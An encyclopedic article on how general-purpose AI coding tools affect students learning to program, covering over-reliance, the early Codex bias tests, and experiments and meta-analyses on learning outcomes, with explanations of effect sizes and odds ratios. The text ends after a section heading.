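# Bias, fairness and over-reliance when students learn programming with general-purpose AI tools

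## How ChatGPT, Copilot and coding agents entered programming courses

General-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot write working programs from a request in ordinary English. Their makers did not design them for courses, but students learning to program use them for coursework, which exists only for what students learn by doing it. Teachers and researchers have raised four concerns: that students come to depend on the tools and learn less, that students cannot see how the tools reach an answer, that the output carries social bias (systematic differences tied to gender, ethnicity or another trait irrelevant to the task), and that the tools treat some students less fairly than others. The concerns about dependence and bias were already in print in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

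### The course before the tools

A first programming course, often called CS1 at universities, teaches the basics of a language such as Python: variables, conditions, loops, functions and lists. Students practise each of these on small exercises, usually "dozens" of them according to *Programming Is Hard* (Becker, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues, 2022), and submit their programs to an automatic checker. The checker runs each program on a set of inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. If a test fails, the student looks for the mistake, fixes the program and submits it again. Marks come partly from this coursework and partly from exams.

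Writing many small programs is meant to build programming skill. To write a loop, a student has to decide what repeats, what changes each time and when to stop. A failed test exposes a gap between what the student thought the program did and what it does, and closing that gap is most of what programmers mean by debugging. Prather, Becker and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Robots are Here*, the report of an international working group, that decades of evidence on how students learn support this approach, but that it may have become obsolete. Craig, Denny and colleagues called it "likely" obsolete in *Generative AI in Programming Education*, the report of a 2025 seminar of 42 specialists.

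The exercises had always given students practice, and a finished program was evidence that the student had practised. Once AI tools could write the program, that evidence became much weaker, and a student could skip the practice without anyone noticing.

### Three kinds of tool on one exercise

These tools all run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code that answers a written request, called a prompt, by producing text or code. The model predicts which fragment of a word or of code is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. OpenAI trained Codex, the model behind the first version of Copilot, on more than 50 million collections of code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work.

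*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex and tested it on short problems, many of which would fit a first course. One requires a function that takes a list of words and returns the longest, or the first of the longest if several tie. If the list is empty, the function must return `None`, Python's value for "nothing".

A code-completion tool, such as the original Copilot, sits inside the editor where the student types. The student writes the function's first line and perhaps a description, the tool displays a suggested body, and one keystroke accepts it. Codex produced this correct answer:

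```python
def longest(strings):
    return max(strings, key=len) if strings else None
```

It also produced a version that sorts the words by length and returns the last one. That version works on `['a', 'bb', 'ccc']`, but on `['a', 'b', 'c']` it returns `'c'` instead of `'a'`. A novice (a student in a first or second programming course) who tries it once on words of different lengths will see nothing wrong.

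A student using a chat assistant such as ChatGPT pastes the exercise into a separate window. The reply usually contains the whole function, an explanation of how `max` and `key=len` work, and an example or two. The student can ask follow-up questions, or paste in a failed attempt and ask only what is wrong with it, but doesn't have to. Teaching tools differ because they usually give hints and withhold full solutions.

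*The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model in a loop that reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. A student can point an agent at the assignment folder and type "do exercise 4". The agent opens the instructions, writes the function, runs the tests, finds that the test for a tie fails, changes the line and runs the tests again. Students used to be expected to learn from such failures, but an agent can now fix them without the student ever seeing them.

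These products have become harder to tell apart. *Agentic Education* (2026) notes that Copilot now has an agent mode that edits several files and runs commands on its own, and that Cursor, a chat-based editor, has also become a full agent. "The students used Copilot" therefore refers to quite different activities in 2022 and in 2026.

### The first warnings

*Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* describes an early comparison with students, from September 2021. Researchers gave Codex every question from two CS1 exams that 71 students had already taken, and graded its answers with the same test cases and the same penalties for wrong submissions. Codex scored 78.5% and 78.0%, which put it 17th in the class. It did badly on questions that forbade a particular language feature, and on a classic exercise about averaging a list of values, it often failed when the list held no valid values.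 In July 2023, Prather's working group repeated the test with GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 scored 99.5% and 94.4%, and only three of the 71 students did better overall. Between the two tests, GitHub made Copilot free for students in June 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

The list of hazards in Chen and colleagues' paper predates all of these releases. It names over-reliance as a key risk. For students, this means accepting wrong answers or skipping practice they need. Codex could suggest code that looked right but did something else, and Chen and colleagues thought novices were especially exposed to this. They also thought that as models improve, people might find it harder to guard against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues,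 2022) describes the method OpenAI had used to look for such hazards.

An appendix to the Codex paper reports an experiment that deserves more attention from teachers. The researchers gave Codex three solved problems, then a new one to solve. When the three solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote buggier code for the new problem than when they were correct. Telling it to write correct code anyway helped only a little. Beginners' files are full of subtle bugs, so this evidence suggests that Codex would have written buggier code for them than for experts, though the experiment did not involve students.

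To test for bias, Chen and colleagues asked Codex to complete functions with names such as `gender` and `race`. Many completions allowed only two genders. For race, most listed a handful of categories, and several listed only "white", "black" or "none". When the researchers prompted for comments about religious groups, words such as "terrorist" appeared more often near "Islam" than near other religions. The prompts were leading, and the model was a research version without output filters. The researchers guessed that the average harm would be lower in ordinary use, because programmers tend to make precise, neutral requests. The tests showed that the model could produce biased code, but not how often students would encounter it in ordinary exercises.

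Becker and colleagues applied these worries to the classroom. They argued that students who get used to automatic suggestions may stop reading the problem statement and so never think through the steps of a solution. They also argued that, because editors mix AI suggestions with older kinds of automatic completion, it is unfair to punish beginners for using one of them if they cannot tell the two apart. An early, weaker form of the concern about hidden reasoning came from Prather and colleagues, who warned that students would receive code they do not understand. Their complaint was more about the code than about the reasoning behind it.

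These texts are now of historical interest. *Programming Is Hard* is openly a position paper, and it based its predictions about learning on what the tools could do and on older research on novice behavior. Its main assumption, that students would adopt the tools quickly, was correct.

### Students and tools in 2026

HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) found that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom, across all subjects, use AI in some way, and 94% use it to help with assessed work. Use is similarly high at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. *Students' love-hate relationship with AI* (Brouet, 2026) reports that more than 90% of students there use AI for coursework and about two-thirds of those users find it effective for weekly homework problems, although the survey received only 359 replies.

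*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a first programming course that permitted AI. Almost all its students used it on at least part of each assignment, mostly to find bugs and to have code explained, and 27 of the 92 who answered the survey had it write code for them. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) identified a group of heavy users who similarly asked often for explanations and debugging help and seldom for finished code. Students near the end of a degree use the tools more intensively. Of 33 respondents in the course that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, 70% had been using AI for programming at least daily before the assignment began, and 55% did not believe they could debug an error without help.

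Teachers describe student use more negatively. Gordon, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report*, asked educators around the world how their students use the tools. The most common answer, in 96 responses from 334 people, was that students generate entire solutions. Of 510 instructors, 87% worried about growing dependency. Teachers see the suspicious submissions while students describe their own good habits, so actual use may well fall between the two accounts. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) points out that most figures on student use are self-reports, which can differ from what students do. Keystroke logs from the CS1 course that permitted AI showed more pasted text than in earlier terms, but the software could not tell where the text came from, so the logs could not show how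 much of it was AI-generated.

The tools' abilities have changed faster than the number of students using them. For years, students in an introductory course at Brown University have programmed the video game Tetris, which usually takes them over a week. According to the university's *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026), AI now programs it in seconds. In spring 2026, when the instructors of an experimental course asked for the game upside down, with pieces that rise, the agent Claude Code began to make mistakes, and one student found the result full of small errors. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code received a one-line request to implement a written specification, the same kind of document as an assignment sheet, and produced a working program that needed no manual edits.

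By October, the best agents could complete many research-level programming tasks. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) took the code that accompanies published computer science papers, deleted each paper's own contribution and asked agents to rebuild it. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, passed 58% of its runs on 48 such tasks. Sixteen of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Homework in a first programming course is far easier, and a teacher should assume that an agent can complete a whole assignment on the first request.

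Experiments with students lag well behind the tools. Across the 71 papers that Prather and colleagues had reviewed by August 2023, the most common models were GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Three months earlier, the most common model had been Codex, which was no longer available. A classroom experiment takes a term to run and longer to publish, and most of those in print by late 2026 tested older chat assistants. Some of their findings will apply less to newer models, such as those where students did poorly because the assistant gave them wrong answers. But there is no reason to expect a better model to help if students did poorly because the assistant did the exercise for them.

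### Three terms for reading the experiments

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the tool. Suppose a lecturer randomly assigns 50 of 100 students to do the term's exercises with a chat assistant and the other 50 to do them without it, then gives everyone a test without AI. The assistant group averages 62 marks and the other group 68. Random assignment should spread strong and weak students about evenly across the groups, so if the gap is larger than luck would produce, the assistant is the likely cause. Comparing students who chose to use AI with those who didn't would not support the same conclusion. Instructors told Gordon and colleagues that weaker students tend to use AI more, and those students would have scored lower anyway.

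An experimenter cannot establish whether an AI tool helped people just by asking them. Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, cites a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers by 19%, although the programmers believed they had worked 20% faster.

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely marks spread around the average. This puts gaps from different tests in the same unit. If the standard deviation here is 12 marks, the effect size is (62 − 68) / 12 = −0.5. If the marks also follow a bell curve, the average student in the assistant group would score higher than only about 31% of the other group.

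An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of an outcome that either happens or does not, such as failing a test. If 20 of the 50 students with the assistant fail and 30 pass, their odds of failing are 20/30, or 0.67. If 10 of the 50 students without it fail and 40 pass, their odds are 10/40, or 0.25. The odds ratio is then 0.67 / 0.25, or about 2.7, where 1 would mean no difference. The share of students who fail only doubles, from 20% to 40%, so an odds ratio of 2.7 does not mean 2.7 times as many failures. The odds ratio and the ratio of failure rates can differ widely when failure is common.

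## What over-reliance means and how it is measured

Over-reliance means accepting the tool's wrong answers or skipping practice the student needs. Students can skip needed practice even when every line of the tool's output is correct.

In research on other uses of AI, the usual definition of over-reliance covers both accepting incorrect output and delegating decisions to an AI system when that is inappropriate, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Its example is a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. This is a mistake because the diagnosis may be wrong. In coursework, delegating can be inappropriate even when the output is certain to be correct, because the purpose of writing the program is to give the student practice.

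### Why a perfect tool would remove only one part

In the exercise that asks for the longest word in a list, a student who submits Codex's sorting version has accepted a wrong answer, because it returns the wrong word when several tie. Another student who submits the correct one-line version has a working program, but has skipped writing the loop that the exercise may have been meant to teach, which stores the longest word so far and compares each new word with it.

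If a tool solved every exercise exactly as set, no student could accept a wrong answer from it, but the second student would be no better off. Better models therefore reduce the first part of over-reliance, which is accepting wrong answers, but not the second.

Some definitions leave the second part out. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities. By this definition, no student could over-rely on a tool that does homework perfectly. The definition works for medical or legal questions, where people just want the right answer, but it is too narrow for a course.

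The tools are already close to this point on first-course exercises. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, argue that students have little reason to inspect the models' code because current models often solve such tasks correctly. They planted bugs in the code so that students would have something to find.

### What people confuse with over-reliance

Frequent use is not in itself over-reliance. A student who asks a chat assistant twenty questions a day may check every answer and still do all the exercises, while a student who asks only once a week may have it solve the only exercise on recursion.

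Over-reliance differs from cheating, which means breaking a course's rules. A student who pastes in a forbidden AI solution to save ten minutes on an exercise they could easily solve has cheated but lost almost no practice. In a course that permits AI, a student can have it do every exercise and learn nothing without breaking any rules.

Offloading means handing mental work to a tool, whether or not this does harm. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gives shopping lists, calculators and satellite navigation as everyday examples. Offloading becomes over-reliance when students hand over work they needed to practise. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts offloading, the deliberate handover of one discrete task, with "cognitive surrender", the adoption of AI output with minimal scrutiny. Surrender leads easily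 to the first part of over-reliance, although a student can also surrender to correct output.

Automation bias, trusting a machine over one's own evidence, is one possible cause of over-reliance. Suppose a student runs the sorting version on `['a', 'b', 'c']`, gets `'c'`, and decides that they must have misread the exercise instead of concluding that the program is wrong. A classmate who submits the same program without running it accepts the same wrong answer out of haste. A teacher who tells students to test their code would help the classmate but not the first student, who had already tested it.

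Over-reliance also differs from the loss of a skill. An experienced programmer who stops writing loops may get rusty, whereas a novice may never learn to write them. Researchers have to test the same people twice to show a loss, but to show that a skill never formed, they have to compare students who used the tool with similar students who practised without it. Reports of professionals whose skills have faded are therefore weak evidence about beginners.

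### Three hard cases

Whether a tool causes over-reliance depends on what the student is there to learn. Most programmers could not work without a compiler, which translates a program into instructions the machine can run, but this dependence does no harm. A first course doesn't ask students to translate programs by hand. Students can also use a debugger to pause a running program and inspect its variables, but they still have to work out what is wrong. In a course on machine code, though, a student who submitted the compiler's output as their own translation would be skipping the practice the course was meant to provide.

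A student who asks for an explanation and then writes the code alone has usually done the practice, unless the explanation is wrong and the student builds on it, or it contains the whole plan. In the second case, writing the code is closer to transcription, and if the exercise was about finding the steps, the tool has done the part that mattered. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts students' requests into questions about a concept, questions about how to implement something specific, and requests for finished code. When a student asks an implementation question, it is unclear whether they have done the practice.

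The hardest case is a student who feels over-reliant on a tool that the course promotes or requires. Cassee and colleagues studied 43 students in a software architecture course at the University of Victoria, where teams designed and built a web application over a semester. The teachers encouraged students to use AI, hoping it would take over routine coding and leave more time for design. Some students came to rely on it for design decisions, then for code they could no longer evaluate. They ended up stuck in a program they had made but did not understand, which made them rely on AI even more. They described shame and frustration, and one called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter".

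Under the definition, students over-relied on AI when they handed over design decisions, which the course existed to teach, but not when they handed over routine code, which the teachers had decided they no longer needed to practise. Students' feelings do not determine whether they over-relied, since someone may feel guilty about routine code that the teachers were happy to see automated, while a teammate who understands nothing feels fine. Calling something over-reliance also does not assign blame. Cassee and colleagues attribute the students' surrender partly to unfamiliar technology, deadlines they could not control and the expectation that they would use AI, all of which came from the course.

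### Planting errors and counting who accepts them

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes reliance as the observable behavior of following or using AI advice, which distinguishes it from trust, an attitude. The most direct way to measure the first part of over-reliance is therefore to give students bad advice and count how often they follow it.

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) studied 50 undergraduates who already knew some Python. Each student worked through 14 problems, and a chatbot offered a recommendation on every one. Eight recommendations were sound, and the other six contained a planted mistake, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of bad recommendations a student followed, and under-reliance as the share of good ones the student rejected.

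The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. None of the traits the researchers measured beforehand, including programming knowledge, confidence and general trust in AI, correlated significantly with over-reliance. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, was less common among students with more programming knowledge (−0.44). A teacher who only tells beginners to distrust AI may therefore reduce over-reliance but lead them to reject more good advice.

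Students who followed more bad advice also trusted the chatbot more afterwards (correlation 0.44) and were more satisfied with it (0.35). Pitts and colleagues suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted suggestion builds trust and the trust lowers scrutiny of the next one. A simpler explanation is that students who failed to notice the mistakes had no reason to be dissatisfied. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also compared ten questionnaire scales with three behaviors in only 50 people, so one or two of the significant correlations could be due to chance.

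This kind of count also does not show how the student reached the decision. A student who checked a recommendation carefully but overlooked the mistake gets the same score as one who never checked it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that most research infers over-reliance from final results in this way, and that fewer studies examine how people behave while using the tool, for example how thoroughly they read, edit or verify its output.

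The experiment by Pădurean and colleagues was much larger, with 917 students in a first C programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in words and an assistant wrote it. The system gave students any code that failed the hidden tests unchanged, and it usually replaced code that passed with a version that ran but contained a small bug. Students more often edited the code directly when the bug was planted than when their own request had caused the failure, in which case they more often reworded the request. Their next attempt also succeeded more often after a planted bug.

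These students could read and repair AI code, but the experiment did not measure blind acceptance. The instructions warned students to expect mistakes, and the system showed them which tests had failed, so they had no reason to think the code was correct.

Neither experiment measures the second part of over-reliance, skipped practice. Doing so requires a later test without the tool, which the experiments on learning include.

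### Asking students about their habits

Surveys are cheaper than experiments and much more common. In the most elaborate one, Choudhuri and colleagues analyzed answers collected between April and June 2025 from 299 STEM students at five North American universities. They were interested in long-term habits. A student who uses AI to skip a hard problem loses a little practice each time, and may stop thinking effort is worthwhile at all if this becomes routine.

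Students rated statements about three habits, about their trust in AI and about how they used it, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. The first habit, reflection, means monitoring one's own understanding and noticing gaps. The second, need for understanding, means wanting to know why something works, beyond getting it to work. The third, critical thinking, means being open to alternatives and skeptical about evidence.

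The statistical method, partial least squares structural equation modeling, first combines the answers to related questions into one score per trait, giving more weight to the questions that best reflect the trait. The trust score, for example, combines four questions. The method then estimates how strongly the scores are related along paths the researchers specified in advance, which here ran from trust to routine use and from routine use to each of the three habits. To judge how much chance could have affected the results, the researchers repeated the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of the 299 students.

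Each arrow has a coefficient in standard deviations. By the model's estimates, students one standard deviation above average in trust were 0.64 above average in routine use. Those one standard deviation above average in routine use were 0.66 below average in reflection, 0.41 below in critical thinking and 0.21 below in need for understanding. By the usual benchmarks, these last three links are large, medium and small, respectively.

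Multiplying the coefficients along the arrows gives the indirect link between trust and a habit, which for critical thinking is 0.64 × −0.41, or about −0.26. Choudhuri and colleagues concluded that trust was related to lower engagement entirely through heavier use. In their account, trust makes students more willing to hand work over to AI, and with repetition they do so by reflex.

Students who enjoy technology for its own sake, are comfortable with risk or feel confident with computers used AI more. Technical courses usually prize these traits. Through heavier AI use, each trait was indirectly linked to lower scores on all three habits, although these links were small, between −0.05 and −0.17. Choudhuri and colleagues describe such students as particularly susceptible, but their analysis shows only that these students use AI more and that heavier users report less engagement. It does not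 show that the same amount of use harms a confident student more than an unconfident one.

The relationships did not differ significantly between junior and senior students, or between students with more and less experience of AI. The survey therefore does not support the idea that students grow out of careless use.

### What one questionnaire cannot show

The causal arrows in the model are assumptions. Heavy AI use may weaken reflection, but students who dislike reflecting may also choose to use AI more, and a single survey would give much the same results in either case. Work pressure could also cause both heavy use and less reflection. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes. Their "cognitive debt cycle", in which handing work over to AI weakens a student's abilities and so makes the tool more necessary, describes change over time, but they surveyed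 each student only once. Researchers would have to question or test the same students repeatedly to observe such a cycle.

The printed results also contain errors. Three of the confidence intervals do not include the estimates they should surround. Two of these look like missing minus signs, but a missing sign cannot explain the third, which is for the indirect link between trust and reflection and runs from −0.54 to −0.45, with an estimate of −0.39. The broad pattern probably holds, but the exact figures should be read with some caution.

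Students may not know how much they over-rely. In the experiment with planted mistakes, Pitts and colleagues asked students afterwards whether they had accepted suggestions without understanding or checking them. Their answers had a correlation of 0.36 with their actual over-reliance, which means the two share about 13% of their variation (0.36 squared). Students have some insight into their own behavior, but a teacher could not identify the over-reliant ones by asking them.

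A questionnaire can also lack the right questions. Cassee and colleagues gave their students fixed-choice items about time saved, learning and the burden of checking AI output, among other things. In open answers and group discussions, students described surrendering their judgment, which these items did not detect. The discussions provide vivid accounts of this experience but cannot show how common it is, because they cover only some people in one course and the researchers left out teams with serious internal conflict.

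None of these questionnaires measures skill, so how much a student reports reflecting does not show whether they can pass an unassisted test.

### Reading what students typed

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying students' actual requests. In *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) collected 962 prompts from 105 first-year students in a University of Sydney software engineering course that permitted AI and taught students to use it. They sorted each prompt into one of six levels according to what the student contributed, ignoring the AI's replies.

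| Level | What the student contributes | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| T0, delegating the problem | Nothing beyond the assignment text, or a bare "fix it" | 15.8% |
| T1, looking up knowledge | A factual question that any student could ask | 25.1% |
| T2, requesting components | A choice of one part to build, such as a formula or a screen | 17.9% |
| T3, specifying constraints | A part to build and the requirements it must meet | 5.3% |
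| T4, analyzing existing systems | Something already built, with an error or question about it | 12.4% |
| T5, exploring designs | Alternatives or constraints to explore, with the decision left to the student | 23.6% |

The levels are not grades, since the kinds of prompts students wrote changed with the stage of the work. In the first week the study covered, when teams were working out requirements, 48% of prompts explored designs. Once students had something to debug, such prompts became rare and analysis of existing work became more common. Among the 27 students who kept the most regular records, the median student used five of the six levels, and about two thirds of the variation in level was within students rather than between them. This is evidence against dividing a class into over-reliant and sensible students.

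Students may delegate somewhat more in weeks with a deadline or a quiz, but Shakiba and Chaffey's study does not establish that they do. In those weeks, 74 of 374 prompts (19.8%) were pure delegation, compared with 78 of 588 (13.3%) in other weeks. The odds ratio is 1.61, and the difference is significant on a standard test. But that test treats every prompt as independent, which can mislead because a few students who delegate habitually and write many prompts in deadline weeks can raise the share on their own. When Shakiba and Chaffey took account of which prompts came from the same student, the odds ratio fell to 1.28, with a plausible range from 0.93 to 1.75 that includes no effect. Of the 27 regular students, 12 delegated more in deadline weeks, eight delegated less and seven did not change.

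The 15.8% figure probably underestimates how often students delegate. Students chose which conversations to put in their journals, and they would be most likely to leave out delegation, even though the teachers had promised that the journals would never reduce their marks. Another 40 students in the course declared that they had not used AI. The course also taught engineering processes, with a tool that needs little or no code, so the shares may not carry over to a programming course. The levels are based only on what students requested, so they do not show whether a student who framed a design question well then accepted a bad answer.

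Automatic logs don't depend on what students choose to report. Ma and colleagues recorded every request that students in an introductory Python course made through the course's own GPT-4o interface, and analyzed 1,290 prompts from 71 students. Many of these students used AI mainly to fix code that had already failed, and seldom to plan. Their patterns of use were unrelated to their exercise scores, but this is weak evidence that the patterns don't matter. Students could resubmit as often as they liked and eventually solved 98% of the exercises they attempted, so scores had little room to differ. The number of submissions students needed did differ between patterns. Even complete logs of a course's own tool miss what a student typed into ChatGPT in another window.

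### Two thirds of 58 studies

Over-reliance is much less well documented than one figure suggests. Elnaffar, Rashidi and Abualkishik (2026), in *Teaching with AI*, reviewed 58 studies of AI in programming education and listed over-reliance and surface learning as a challenge in 38 of them, about two thirds. In their abstract they describe over-reliance "resulting in superficial learning", but in the body of the review they write more cautiously that many studies "warned" that students might skip deep learning. Alenezi presents these warnings as findings, citing the review as reporting over-reliance "producing superficial learning" in roughly two thirds of the studies.

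Elnaffar and colleagues do not say how many of the 38 studies measured over-reliance. Their appendix summarizes each of the 58 in a few words, which allows a rough count. In 31 summaries the listed challenges include over-reliance, dependency, overuse or shallow learning. Only about five of these also report something students did, or how they scored, that bears directly on it:

- Rahe and Maalej found that students often copied complete code.
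- Amoozadeh and colleagues found that a third of students pasted in the full problem description, and that only 30% verified what came back.
- Akçapınar and Sidan found that students readily accepted misinformation from a chatbot.
- An earlier study by Ma, Chen and Konomi found that the most AI-reliant group had higher assignment scores and lower final grades.
- Lepp and Kaimre found that frequent users performed worse.

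Two more studies arguably count. One reports that beginners' results fell by 15%, and the other that students with Copilot began prompting straight away instead of first reading and understanding the task. About five to seven studies therefore measured something relevant, and about 24 to 26 only mentioned the concern. The count is approximate because a short summary may omit a measurement from the original study. Four of the 31 are reviews or concept papers, which mostly repeat other people's concerns. Some of the measurements are also weak. For example, frequent users may perform worse because struggling students ask for more help.

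*Beyond the Benefits* (Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a larger review with similar findings, examined 224 papers on the harms of AI in computing education and recorded what evidence each one offered. Many described harms only hypothetically. Harms to how students acquire and apply knowledge had the highest proportion backed by evidence, but this was only 28.2%, even though the review counted surveys and interviews as measurement.

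## What students can do afterwards without the tool

Unassisted tests, which students take without AI, can reveal whether skipped practice costs them anything. The usual argument that it does has four steps:

1. People learn to program through effortful practice.
2. AI tools do the work that would have been the practice.
3. Students let the tools do it.
4. So students who have the tools learn less.

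### The argument from lost practice

Research on learning, summarized in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), supports the claim about effort. Easier practice can raise scores during practice without producing the best long-term retention. "Desirable difficulties", such as retrieving an answer from memory, may feel harder at the time and improve performance later. A student whose homework went smoothly therefore has little evidence that they learned much from it.

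But writing every line may not be the most useful kind of effort. Programming courses also use worked examples, which are complete solutions for students to study, and Parsons problems, which give students the correct lines of a program in scrambled order. In a Parsons version of the longest-word exercise, the student would get the loop, the comparison and the line that stores the new word, and would have to work out that the comparison goes inside the loop. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which students solved Parsons problems much faster than they wrote or fixed code, and learned about as much.

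This disproves the claim that students learn only by writing code themselves, so a tool that supplies the lines need not do harm. But a student solving a Parsons problem still has to think about the order of the steps, unlike one who pastes in a finished program. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that students learn little from exercises they haven't thought about.

Whether the tools remove practice is less clear. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compares how people rated 26 aspects of programming with AI and without it. With AI, people reported that they less often searched documentation, stepped through code with a debugger or broke problems into parts, and that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported little or no difference in writing original code, fixing bugs or solving hard problems on their own.

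Screen recordings suggest a larger change than these self-reports do. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, watched programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library. The median programmer with an AI assistant ran into one error, compared with three for the median programmer without one. The programmers with the assistant also spent much less time actively coding.

A tool can also give students more practice by getting them past exercises that would have stopped them. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment, children with access to Codex completed 91% of the course's tasks, compared with 79% for children without it. The children with Codex may have struggled less with each task, but they reached more topics.

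Not all students hand over the work, either. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, observed 29 students who had ChatGPT for three short exercises in C. Fifteen pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The children with Codex submitted its code unchanged on 49% of the tasks where they used it. Fourteen of the 33 children did this on more than half of the tasks, but ten did it on fewer than four of the 45.

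The argument therefore applies only to some students on some exercises. If delegation harms learning, an experiment that compares everyone who had a tool with everyone who did not will understate the harm to those who delegate, because the tool group also includes students who lost no practice.

Finally, students might learn more from a tool's explanations than they lose by practising less. The best evidence for this comes from outside programming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They chose at random who could use AI. On an unassisted test immediately afterwards, students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3% (effect size 0.28). A week later they were still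 3.9 points ahead (effect size 0.21).

Both groups spent about the same total time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Most of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. Only 9% had it do the work for them, and the gains faded in this group.

This result may not carry over to programming. The tests covered facts and concepts, and writing the essay was only one way to learn them. In a programming course, writing the program is much closer to the skill being taught, and a student can understand an explanation of loops without being able to write a loop. Still, the experiment is good evidence that writing less does not always mean learning less.

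### Ten studies pooled

A course's marks alone cannot show how using AI affects what students can later do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap may have little to do with AI. Researchers also need a comparison group that learned without the tool.

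*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of learning to program, published between 2023 and 2025, with 1,069 participants in total. Each study compared the exam scores of students who had learned with AI and students who had learned without it. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of separate studies and gives the more precise ones more weight.

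The table converts the results into percentiles of the group without AI, again assuming that marks follow a bell curve. If AI had no effect, the average student in the AI group would be at the 50th percentile. The 95% intervals give the range of average effects that are plausible given the data.

| Studies | Effect size (interval) | Percentile of the average AI student (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.47) | 56th (43rd to 68th) |
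| Seven that barred AI from the test | −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24) | 48th (36th to 59th) |
| Three that allowed AI in the test | 0.76 (0.24 to 1.28) | 78th (59th to 90th) |

The overall figure of 0.14 is not very informative because it mixes two effects. Trattner separates how much a tool adds to performance while people are using it from how earlier use changes what they can do later without it. In the three studies that allowed AI during the test, only the AI group could use it, so the tool's help could raise their scores even if they had learned nothing extra. Only the seven studies that barred AI from the test address the later effect.

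The 0.76 is also uncertain because of the risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in a study's design distorted its result. Maier and colleagues rated this risk "high" or "critical" for all three studies that allowed AI in the test. They gave lower ratings, "moderate" or "some concerns", to four of the seven that barred it.

### Why an average near zero does not mean harmless

An effect of −0.06 would move the average student from the 50th percentile to the 48th, which hardly matters. But the interval extends from −0.36, a drop to the 36th percentile that would worry teachers, to 0.24, a modest benefit. The data do count against the most alarming claims, since an average loss of half a standard deviation lies outside the interval.

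To show that the tools are harmless on average, researchers would have to decide in advance how small an effect is too small to matter, and then find an interval entirely within that range. If the limit were 0.2 in either direction, the interval from −0.36 to 0.24 would cross it at both ends. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* found no significant difference between programming with and without AI on 14 of its 26 items, but when tested for equivalence, only four of those met this stricter standard.

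The studies' results also differ by much more than chance would explain. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 0.25 across studies. Whether the test allowed AI accounts for about 45% of this, which leaves a variance of about 0.14, or a standard deviation of about 0.37. If the true effects of studies that barred AI follow a bell curve around −0.06, about two thirds of them lie between −0.43 and 0.31. The tools would then do real harm in some courses and real good in others, and a teacher could not tell from the average which to expect.

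The programming language, study length, student level and type of AI interface explained none of the remaining variation. The analysis included only 11 results, so this is weak evidence that they don't matter.

Secret AI use in the comparison group can also hide a difference, because it makes the two groups more alike. Maier and colleagues note that many of the studies did not control who used AI. In a pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did so despite stricter instructions. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

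### An early result without significant harm

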